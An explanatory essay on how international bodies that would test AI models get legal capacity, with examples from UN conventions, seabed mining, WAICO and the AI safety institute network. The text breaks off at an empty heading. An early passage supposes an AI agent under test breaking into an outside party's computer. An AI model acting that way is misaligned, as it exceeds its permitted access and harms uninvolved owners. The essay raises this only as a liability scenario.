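# Legal capacity of international bodies that govern emerging technologies

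## What legal capacity is and why a body that tests technology needs it

Legal capacity is the power to take actions that the law treats as one's own, such as signing a contract, buying a building or bringing a lawsuit. Adults and companies have it. An international body, which several governments or agencies set up to work on a shared problem, can do these things only if some law treats it as a legal person or if another legal person acts in its place. Much of the standard wording on legal capacity for the United Nations and its agencies dates from the 1940s. The question of whether a body has legal capacity comes up again whenever a new technology gets its own international body, as happened with nuclear energy, satellite communications and the internet's naming system, and as is happening now with artificial intelligence (AI).

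Much international work doesn't require legal capacity. Officials can meet, compare notes and issue a joint statement without their group being a legal person. Testing is harder to do this way, because the tester handles someone else's valuable property and keeps records that other people would like to see.

### An evaluator and an unreleased model

Suppose several governments run an evaluator together, and an AI company wants it to test a new model some weeks before release. The company will first ask for an access agreement, the contract under which a developer lets an outside evaluator test a model, usually with confidentiality terms. The two sides have to settle whether the evaluator only sends questions to the model over a network connection or receives a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief could run elsewhere. They also have to settle what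 the evaluator may publish and who pays if something goes wrong. The company's lawyers will want to know who the other party is and whether a court would hold it to its promises.

Testing also produces records, so the evaluator holds sensitive material of its own as well as the company's secrets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links the testing institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says that evaluators who adjust a test as they go should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They can also keep test questions or answers private, because a model that has trained on them may score higher than its abilities warrant. Some of this material is dangerous in itself. Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators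 to be open about aims and methods but to withhold sensitive chemical, biological and cyber test sets and findings on how to bypass a model's safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

A contractor might copy the weights, or an AI agent under test might break into a computer whose owner has no part in the arrangement. The company or the computer's owner would then want compensation from somebody, and the evaluator might want compensation from the contractor.

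### Personality, capacity and immunity

The evaluator's legal position depends on three things that people often run together.

*International legal personality* is the status of holding rights and duties under international law, separate from those of the member states. A body uses it mainly in dealings with states and other international bodies. Under the treaty clause for ITER, the international fusion project, that Law Insider's *Legal Personality* reproduces, ITER's personality includes "the capacity to conclude agreements with States and/or international organizations". Our evaluator might use the same power to agree with a government on how its inspectors enter the country. The UN Charter has no such sentence, so the International Court of Justice had to infer the UN's personality in its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion.

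*Legal capacity* is the power to perform particular legal acts, above all to make contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings. A body usually exercises it under national law. Entering into the access agreement is one such exercise, because the other party, a company, ordinarily contracts under national law too.

*Privileges and immunities* are exemptions from national law, such as protection from lawsuits, searches and taxes. An important one for a body that tests technology is the inviolability of archives, which means that national authorities may not search, seize or demand a protected body's documents and data.

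A body may have to collect these from several documents. Its constituent instrument is the treaty, resolution or statute that creates it and states its functions. Its headquarters agreement is a separate agreement with the host state, where it has its seat, and covers its legal status, premises, staff and immunities. The New Development Bank (2022), which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded by treaty, has such an agreement with China. The agreement's preamble treats the bank's international personality as already established, and the agreement then sets out the bank's status and immunities in China.

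That the three can come apart is clearest from bodies that had one and lacked another.

**Personality without capacity.** Twenty Arab states and Palestine signed the treaty that set up the Arab Monetary Fund and gave it "independent juridical personality" and the right to own property, contract and litigate. The Fund later sued its former director-general in England, alleging that he had stolen about $50 million. In 1990 the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because, in its view, the Fund lacked capacity to sue. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision in *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others* (1991). Lord Templeman held that a treaty cannot by itself create a corporation that English courts will recognise. But the United Arab Emirates, the Fund's host state, had issued a decree that turned the treaty's text into domestic law and so, in his view, created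 a corporate body. (Lord Lowry thought that the decree merely recognised an international organisation.) Without the decree, the Fund could not have sued in London, where it had more than $235 million on deposit, even though its members had given it full personality. Lord Templeman accepted that in some countries a treaty becomes domestic law on ratification, so the problem may never arise there.

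The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has permanent staff, a budget and field offices, but the OSCE's *Status under international law* states that it has no legal status under international law. The British government took the same view in its notes to the International Organisations Act 2005, under *Section 4 The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe*. The Act nonetheless lets Britain give the OSCE legal capacity and immunities. Austria, the host state, has dealt with the OSCE's status and immunities there in the *Agreement Between the Republic of Austria and the OSCE*. This arrangement is weak because each state decides for itself. Only a quarter of participating states have implemented the common decision on capacity and immunities that they adopted in 1993. One OSCE mission could not open bank accounts, enter into contracts or import equipment,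 some of it vital for security, according to an essay on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog.

A body can have legal capacity without immunity, as any ordinary company does. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London that bought and sold tin to steady its price, was sometimes in the same position. It ran out of money in 1985. The House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989) explains that a British order of 1972 gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate" in one article and immunity from lawsuits in the next. The immunity did not apply if the Council expressly waived it, or when a creditor sought to enforce certain arbitration awards. In those situations the Council could still make contracts, and a creditor could take it to court, as with any company.

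### The standard clause

The usual starting point is Article 104 of the Charter of the United Nations, which gives the UN, in the territory of each member, "such legal capacity as may be necessary" for its functions and purposes. Article 105 covers immunities separately. Article 104 does not list specific powers, but Section 1 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (General Assembly of the United Nations, 1946) does. It recognises the UN's "juridical personality" and lists three powers. The UN can make contracts, it can buy and sell both "immovable and movable property", and it can "institute" lawsuits.

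Drafters have copied this list ever since. It appears again in the 1947 convention for the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. The commentary in UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) describes both conventions as frequent models for new intergovernmental bodies. The Tin Council's treaty used almost the same words.

The evaluator needs the capacity to contract so that it can sign the access agreement, hire staff, rent computing power and buy insurance. A body without this capacity has to use substitutes, such as the memorandums of understanding that the OSCE often uses in place of legally enforceable documents. A memorandum may be enough for minor arrangements, but a developer who hands over model weights under one has little to rely on except goodwill.

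The property power covers land and buildings ("immovable") and almost everything else that can be owned ("movable"), including the servers that store test results. It doesn't give the evaluator ownership of what is on those servers. A developer would normally keep its rights in the model weights and only permit the evaluator to use them, so the access agreement has to set out that permission.

The third power, to "institute" proceedings, is the power to start them, so the evaluator could sue the contractor who copied the weights. The list does not cover claims against the evaluator. The United Nations convention deals with such claims separately. Section 2 protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity, and section 29 requires it to provide some other way of settling contract disputes. The founders of the Arab Monetary Fund instead allowed suits against the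 Fund in the courts of its host state. Founders who copied only the three-part list from the 1946 text would have left open whether the developer could sue the evaluator.

Two limits in Article 104 also matter to a tester. First, it gives the UN only the capacity its functions require. The specialised agencies convention similarly ties the reading of its clauses to the functions in each agency's constituent instrument. If the evaluator's founding document mentioned only dialogue and training, an opponent could argue that storing a company's model weights falls outside its powers. Second, Article 104 binds only UN members, and a similar clause for the evaluator would bind only the states that joined it. A developer in another state would have to find out whether its own courts would recognise the evaluator, a question the English courts faced with the Arab Monetary Fund.

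Even a state that joins the body may not thereby give it legal capacity in domestic law. Britain belonged to the Tin Council and had agreed to the standard clause in both the treaty and the headquarters agreement. The House of Lords explained that neither document was part of English law, and that the Council's power to contract in London came from a domestic order made in 1972. The Act that authorised the order required both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft first. If Britain joined an international evaluator, the evaluator would face a similar step before it could safely sign a contract with a British developer as a treaty organisation.

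### Four ways to stand behind a signature

Most writing on AI institutions sorts them by what they would do. The literature review *International AI Institutions* groups 49 proposals under seven functions, such as building scientific consensus or enforcing standards, and lists the choice between a formal organisation and an informal club as an open question. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang suggests a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility, which is close to the evaluator here. It would have its own protocol and voting rules and be accountable to the council of a larger treaty body. This leaves open whether the facility or the larger body would sign an access agreement, which depends on the protocol's terms on legal capacity.

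Sorted by legal form, the options come down to four:

- A *treaty organisation* is a body that states create by treaty, with organs and a legal personality of its own.
- An *informal network* is a standing group of governments or agencies that has no legal person of its own and acts through its members.
- A *hosted body* is a panel, secretariat or unit that uses the legal capacity of the organisation it sits in.
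- A *private-law body* is an association, foundation or company that its founders form under one state's ordinary law to do international work.

AI already has an example of each form. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026, is treaty-based. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Magliveras (2026) discusses both. The Network is an informal body, and the Partnership on AI, a US non-profit whose members have written frameworks on synthetic media and algorithmic fairness, is a private one. These examples illustrate only legal form, since not all of them test models. The table gives the default answers if a body of each form took on the evaluator's job.

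| Form | AI example | Who signs the access agreement | Who owns the evaluator's records | Whom a claimant sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | WAICO | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, unless immunity protects it |
| Informal network | The Network | A member institute or its government | The member that ran the test | That member or its government |
| Hosted body | UN scientific panel on AI | The host organisation (here the UN) | The host organisation | The host organisation, unless immunity protects it |
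| Private-law body | Partnership on AI | The association, foundation or company | The association, foundation or company | The association, foundation or company, normally without immunity |

A contract can change some of these answers, for example by returning all records to the developer after the test, but it still needs a party with the legal capacity to sign it. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the Network's joint test of AI agents with other members' institutes (NAAIMES, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). A developer who wanted to give such a group an unreleased model would need to find out which institute would sign, whether that institute could bind the others, and whose law would apply to the copies.

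## The case for a treaty organisation of its own

People who want a treaty organisation for AI usually want it to hold rights against governments, such as a right to inspect a data centre or to receive reports of serious accidents, and not only to sign contracts, as an ordinary company can. They also want every member state to be required to recognise it as a legal person, and they want it to be independent of any one government, including its host government. They argue that only a treaty can give a body all of this, because a state normally takes on a legal duty only by consenting to it, and a treaty is the usual way to consent.

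Jianyun Huang argues for a separate treaty organisation on Völkerrechtsblog. A company can train an AI model in one country and offer it in another within seconds, so each national regulator sees only part of what happens, and developers may move to wherever the rules are weakest. Huang considers the alternatives too weak, because the International Telecommunication Union can recommend standards but can't compel anyone to follow them, and private groups can influence governments but have no authority over them. Huang's main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, verify designs and take environmental samples. A treaty body would also give states an equal vote in its plenary, which matters to countries with no leading AI company of their own.

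Huang concedes that states took many years to agree on the IAEA's statute and that its members' differing interests often produce deadlock. To address this, Huang proposes a framework convention with light duties, to which states add protocols as they agree on more. One of Huang's own examples suggests that light duties may be effective. Nearly all states have adopted the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, although it relies on no sanctions and its founding treaty only requires a state that departs from a standard to notify the organisation. Because this duty comes from a treaty, the example supports Huang's choice of legal form, but it lends less support to the enforcement powers that Huang also wants.

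A group of national leaders made a more cautious proposal in a statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts leaders and ministers from 21 countries as signatories, together with the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

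The leaders only partly support the case for a treaty organisation. "Consider" is a weak verb, and building on existing mechanisms could also mean creating a new unit inside the UN. Standard-setting doesn't need a treaty either. Verification is the part of their proposal that supports having one, at least if the body is to check governments as well as companies, because a government that hasn't agreed to inspections can turn the inspectors away.

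### From signature to a working organisation

A signing ceremony doesn't by itself produce a body that can rent an office. If several governments chose a treaty for the evaluator described earlier, they would have to get through roughly these steps:

1. **Signature.** Representatives sign the text. If the treaty requires ratification, their states are not yet bound by it, though they should avoid defeating its purpose in the meantime.
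2. **Ratification.** Each state approves the treaty under its own constitution and notifies the depositary, the government or organisation that looks after the original.
3. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified. The number is up to the drafters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed 60 ratifications and the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) needed 25.
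4. **The capacity clause.** If the treaty has one, it now begins to apply.
5. **The headquarters agreement.** The organisation negotiates this with its host state.
6. **The immunities agreement.** Many founding treaties leave the details of immunity to a second agreement, which states have to negotiate and join separately.
7. **National implementing law.** Some countries must still pass a domestic measure, as Britain did for the Tin Council.

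The last three can come in a different order, and some bodies start work before all of them are complete.

IRENA, which promotes renewable energy from its seat in Abu Dhabi, had legal personality before its members had settled its immunities. States began signing its statute in January 2009, and the statute entered into force in July 2010. Article XIII gives the agency international legal personality and, subject to each member's national legislation, the domestic legal capacity that its functions require, but it leaves immunities to a separate agreement to be decided by members. IRENA's *Draft Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2012) reports that the Director-General submitted a draft to the first meeting of the agency's Council. The Council passed it to a legal committee, which agreed on a number of changes, and had the draft on its agenda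 again in November 2012. The text that went to the agency's Assembly, IRENA's *Agreement on Privileges and Immunities for the International Renewable Energy Agency* (2013), is dated 13 January 2013, two and a half years after the statute took effect.

An agency in this position can have the capacity to contract well before it has a general agreement on immunity. The evaluator could therefore sign an access agreement in its first year and store a developer's model weights in a member state whose courts could still order it to hand them over. A headquarters agreement would protect it from such orders only in the host state.

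Drafters can narrow the gap by putting more into the founding treaty, as states did for the International Criminal Court. According to the preamble of the United Nations' *国际刑事法院特权和豁免协定* (2002), the Court's 1998 statute had already given it legal personality, legal capacity and the immunities it needs in every member's territory. The 2002 agreement, which covers the Court's privileges and immunities, supplied the detail.

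The treaty behind the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a more useful model for a body that conducts inspections. It grants capacity and immunities in general terms and leaves their definition to agreements with individual states. But the OPCW's template for these agreements, OPCW's *禁止化学武器组织与[协定国]关于禁止化学武器组织特权和豁免的协定*, notes that the treaty's own verification annex sets out the immunities of staff during inspections, so inspectors need not wait for each government to sign. The founders of an AI evaluator could likewise protect testers and their records in the treaty itself and leave officials' tax exemptions for later agreements.

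National law can lag behind even an old international obligation. Britain's membership of the World Trade Organization began to cover Jersey, a self-governing island, on 1 January 2021. The 1994 founding agreement then required Jersey to grant immunities to the organisation's diplomats. Jersey's minister put forward the States of Jersey's *Draft World Trade Organization (Privileges and Immunities) (Jersey) Regulations 202-* (2021) on 20 September, nearly nine months later.

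### How far WAICO has come

China proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. No country formally announced its membership until the signing a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The 29 states that signed on 16 July 2026, as listed in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), were:

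- in Asia, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan;
- in Africa, Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia;
- elsewhere, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures, by Dominica on 30 July and by Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

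Supporters' reasons concern participation more than legal form. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." A treaty organisation with open membership offers such a seat. Article 10 of the Agreement opens WAICO to all states without criteria, although its Council must approve each application.

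According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the Agreement, WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council, which takes the decisions and can create subsidiary bodies. Its work covers only civilian AI. It is meant to match supply and demand among members, help them build up their capabilities, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. The functions Magliveras lists do not include testing models or inspecting anyone. Huang, writing eight days after the signing, argued for a WAICO that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance with them. States could still move in that direction, and Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue binding principles or guidelines without a further treaty. But being founded by treaty has not so far given WAICO the rights against states that its academic supporters want.

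Article 9 allows an unusually wide range of funding. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, and the Council may take account of their level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also raise "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services. These arrangements depend on WAICO being able to make contracts and hold property. They could also create a conflict of interest if WAICO ever took up testing, because an AI company could then be helping to fund the body that judged its models.

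The voting rules matter most while membership is small. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and the Council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. The Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, two would be a quorum and one vote in favour could carry a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, since two-thirds of two votes, rounded up, is two. Either way, two states could run the organisation. If all 38 signatories joined, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes would carry a decision if all 26 voted.

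China's legislature ratified the Agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to do so and would push for the organisation to start operating (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government then accepted the Agreement by resolution and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 18 November).

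It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the Agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but later gives the same date for the Russian resolution. The date fits the resolution better, because the Agreement needs three states to take effect and China and Russia are only two. Kazakhstan is a plausible third. Its AI ministry put the draft out for public comment before the signing and expected no negative legal consequences from joining, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. However, this is only a guess about Kazakhstan's intentions and does not show that it has ratified the Agreement.

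The Agreement's treatment of WAICO's legal status is also uncertain. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says the Agreement describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" with its headquarters in Shanghai. That wording suggests the founders intended a separate legal person, but it does not replace a clause on contracts, property and lawsuits. Magliveras mentions no such clause, nor any provision on immunities.

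China proposed WAICO, will host it, acts as its depositary and was the first to ratify its treaty. Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". This could change, since the plan is for the Council to consider geographical balance when electing its chair and for every member to pay. For now, though, WAICO's treaty basis would do little to reassure a developer worried about government influence.

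### A draft with inspectors but no capacity clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, has drafted a treaty with much stronger powers. Article III of the draft published online would set up an International Superintelligence Agency to verify that states comply. According to a note to the article, the treaty has to create the agency because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which already existed when states gave it the job of verification under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

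The agency would have three organs. A conference of all parties, each with one vote, would set policy and adopt the budget. An Executive Council of 15 would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. It could approve a challenge inspection by a simple majority, so no permanent member could veto one. A Technical Secretariat would track chips, verify how their owners use them and oversee controls on research. Members would fund the regular budget through contributions on a scale derived from the UN's.

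The Director-General's power to change the rules urgently is an especially clear example of why the draft needs to be a treaty. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of the computing clusters that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Governments would therefore be agreeing in advance to let an official tighten their obligations with immediate effect. An informal network or a private association could recommend such a change, but states could legally ignore it.

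*Article III* has no clause on legal personality, capacity or immunities, even though it provides for one division for administration and finance and another for legal affairs. The agency would have to hire inspectors, buy equipment and store sensitive data about chips from its first weeks. A court might infer its legal personality, as happened with the UN, but it would be odd to rely on that when the standard clause is only two or three lines long. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft's notes cite as a precedent, covers the OPCW's legal capacity in the same article that creates its organs. *Article III* could do the same, or the clause could go in another article or a protocol.

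### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, is the most complete working example of a treaty body that deals with companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), it administers mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Mining firms sign contracts with it, give it valuable survey data and can bring claims against it before an international tribunal. The Convention therefore already contains most of the provisions the AI evaluator would need.

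Article 176 gives the Authority international legal personality and the legal capacity it needs for its functions. The Convention also sets out the main immunities, whereas IRENA's statute left them for later. Nobody can sue the Authority unless it expressly waives its immunity (Article 178). Governments may not search or seize its property (Article 179), its archives are inviolable wherever they are (Article 181), and it is exempt from direct taxes (Article 183). These provisions took effect with the Convention in 1994. States still added a protocol on immunities in 1998, which took effect in 2003, and the Authority signed its headquarters agreement with Jamaica in 1999.

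Under Article 153 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can work in the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, only if a member state sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality, or the state or its nationals must effectively control it. The company submits a plan of work to the International Seabed Authority, and the plan becomes a contract once a technical commission has reviewed it and the Authority's Council has approved it. The Authority can inspect the company's installations in the Area. The company has security of tenure, so the Authority may suspend or end the contract only on limited grounds, such as serious, persistent and wilful violations that continue after warnings (Annex III, Article 18). By 2025 the Authority had about thirty contracts in force, all for exploration.

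Sponsorship would be worth copying for AI. The company owes duties under its contract, and the sponsoring state has a separate duty to ensure that the company meets them. If an AI developer needed a sponsoring state to submit a model, the evaluator could turn to that state when the developer stopped responding. The choice of law is also useful, because neither side has to accept the other's national law. The contract's own terms, the Authority's rules, the Convention and compatible international law govern the contract (Annex III, Article 21).

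Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a mining contractor must give the International Seabed Authority the data that the Authority's organs need for their work (Annex III, Article 14). The Authority may not disclose proprietary data to outsiders. It may share such data with the Enterprise, its own mining arm and a possible competitor of the contractors, only if they concern areas reserved for the Authority. Data needed for rules on environmental protection and safety don't count as proprietary, except for equipment designs. A similar provision could help an AI evaluator by establishing in advance that developers can't use trade secrecy to keep safety findings out of safety rules. It would be harder to draft for AI, because a finding about how to bypass a model's safeguards is both safety data and dangerous information.

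Article 168 bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information, even after they leave. A company harmed by a leak can have the Authority bring the staff member before a tribunal, and can take part in the case. If the tribunal recommends dismissal, the Secretary-General must dismiss the person. The Authority is also liable for the actual damage caused by the breach (Annex III, Article 22).

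Contractors need somewhere to bring claims against the International Seabed Authority because it is immune from suit in national courts. Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets them take it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Chamber can hear claims about the meaning of a contract, acts that harm a contractor's legitimate interests, and damage for which the Authority is liable. A company that the Authority has refused a contract can also bring a claim there if it has a sponsor and meets the other conditions. Either party can instead send a dispute over the contract's interpretation to commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about the Convention to the Chamber (Article 188).

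This protection is limited because the Chamber may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or strike down the Authority's rules (Article 189). By mid-2025 the Chamber had given only one advisory opinion, in 2011, on the duties of sponsoring states, and had decided no contractor's claim. The system seems well designed, but nobody knows how it would handle a large claim for leaked data.

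A more basic difference between the Authority and an AI evaluator is their leverage over companies. Under the Convention, no company can obtain a right to minerals in the Area without the Authority, so a mining firm has a strong reason to accept inspections and hand over data. An AI developer already owns its model and can release it without an international body's consent. A treaty that copied every article on contracts and confidentiality could still attract no developers unless member states also made testing a condition of selling or using a model on their territory.

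### States that stay outside

One objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, for example, never became a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the International Seabed Authority. It signed a 1994 agreement that revised the mining rules largely to meet the objections of industrial countries, but it did not ratify that either.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, directing officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law, including permits for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Within days the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for rights in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries of the firm, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts with the Authority. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General,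 maintained that the ban on claims outside the Convention's system binds all states, members or not. The US holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas that it never gave up. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its technical commission to look into possible breaches by contractors. The US ocean agency went ahead, and in January 2026 changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together.

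The Authority still has some hold over the firm. It can act against subsidiaries that break their contracts, and it can remind Nauru and Tonga of their duties as sponsors. Article 137 also forbids members to recognise mineral rights acquired outside the system, which could make the minerals harder to process or sell in member states. But the Authority can't order the United States to withdraw a licence, and it has no inspectors who could board a US-licensed ship without US consent.

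Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that members could similarly influence outsiders indirectly, through their markets. A developer that wanted customers in member states would have to accept the tests, wherever it was based. Europe's data protection law spread in roughly this way. But Huang, who favours a treaty, notes that the EU's AI Act has not yet had the influence abroad that its supporters hoped for. The method also works only if members' markets are too valuable for developers to give up.

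The present proposals look weak on that test. WAICO includes China but not the United States. Stanciuc points out that neither country signed the September statement, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. Britain's prime minister has nevertheless said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Magliveras expects some states never to join WAICO, if only because they have binding rules of their own, and gives the European Union as an example. The superintelligence draft reserves Council seats for the United States and China but doesn't oblige either of them to ratify.

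An evaluator created by a treaty that the United States had not joined could still offer an American developer a contract, and the developer might accept because of its customers in other countries. The evaluator would then rely on the developer's consent, much as a private testing company does, and it could face the same difficulty in an American court that the Arab Monetary Fund faced in England.

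## The case for an informal network that acts through its members

Most of the steps in setting up a treaty organisation serve to create a new legal person. Supporters of an informal network would not create one. Several governments already have a technical agency that can hire staff, rent computing power and sign contracts, either in its own name or through the public body it belongs to. If these agencies agree on methods and divide up the work, they can start at once and change the plan at their next meeting without a formal amendment.

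The international network of AI safety institutes began with little formal structure. Governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats this statement as the Network's founding document. The statement suggests that cooperation "may include" shared research and jointly developed tests, but it does not mention leadership or voting, so by default members decide by consensus or opt in project by project. Three members ran a joint test before the Network's first meeting, which was held in San Francisco in November 2024.

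*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) treats the Network as a gathering of entities that is not yet an entity itself. At the time, it had no secretariat. The British and American institutes organised the meetings and passed on information, with help from agencies such as the US State Department, and national governments provided the funding.

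Legal capacity therefore belongs to the members, or to the organisations they are part of. CSIS found that the institutes belong to quite different kinds of organisation. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the British one is part of a government department, while Singapore's is part of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Some institutes already have their own agreements with developers on early access to models. But membership of the Network doesn't let one institute sign for another, so a developer that wanted five of them to test its model would need five agreements, or one signed by all five.

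The Network has already changed its focus once, in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and replaced the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes with one about measurement and evaluation. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the centre's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". All ten members stayed, whereas if a treaty had fixed the Network's purpose as AI safety, they might have had to choose between amending it and losing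 the United States.

The Network's publications in its own name are mostly guidance, which each member can choose whether to follow. In February 2026 it released a list of agreed points, which are set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should fix their objective before they start, but they did not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. The first full guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year, and the institute expects the next round to concentrate on AI agents.

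The network's speed depends partly on its having only ten members. CSIS warns that a larger group could be less nimble. It suggests admitting only countries that can show they would contribute, and giving a greater say to members that provide more money and expertise. Adan and colleagues would instead admit more countries but sort them into tiers, with votes only for those that have an established institute.

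### What the joint tests involved

The Network's three joint tests are the best evidence of what it can do without legal personality.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first joint test in October and November 2024. They gave three public sets of questions to Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9% on school mathematics, while the Americans measured 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the gap came from differences in how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Government scientists can do this kind of work by meeting every week, and a treaty seems unlikely to have added anything.

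For the second test, which members presented in Paris in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a study of safeguards in ten languages. The study covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights are also open to download. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes checked the answers in languages their staff knew well. Britain led a separate cybersecurity study of Mistral Large, using one public set of tasks and one that France had developed internally. France thus let another member use test material that wasn't public. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on common software at the start saved time compared with the first test.

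The third test, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. This time one of the two models that acted as agents was closed, meaning its developer does not release the weights. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tasks on two open-source models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names neither the closed model nor its developer.

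Open models are convenient here because each institute can download the same model under the developer's public licence and run it on its own machines, with no access agreement. The Network's accounts do not give this as the reason for choosing them. The first account gives no reason. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the full report on the second test, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain only why they wanted two models to compare. Seah and colleagues wanted models that varied in size and access, so they included a closed one. Their account of how they selected the models does not mention an agreement with the closed model's developer. The institutes may have used that model as paying customers do.

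The tests show that members can work together on models that are already available, but they do not show that the Network could handle an unreleased one. Adan and colleagues advised it not to try for now, because they thought the information was too sensitive to spread across ten members with uneven security. Companies might also prefer to choose their partners one by one, and the Network cannot pressure them, whereas the American and British governments can pressure companies based in their own countries. CSIS adds that some institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. In practice, one institute would test the model under its own agreement and tell the others whatever that agreement allowed.

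Members can also choose whether to take part. The United States helped lead the first test and contributed analysis to the second, but it isn't among the participants listed for the third, although the cybersecurity team used American software. It hosted the San Diego meeting a few months later. An informal network can tolerate such absences, but an evaluator that had promised a developer results by a certain date couldn't if it needed American staff to produce them.

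### What a memorandum of understanding creates

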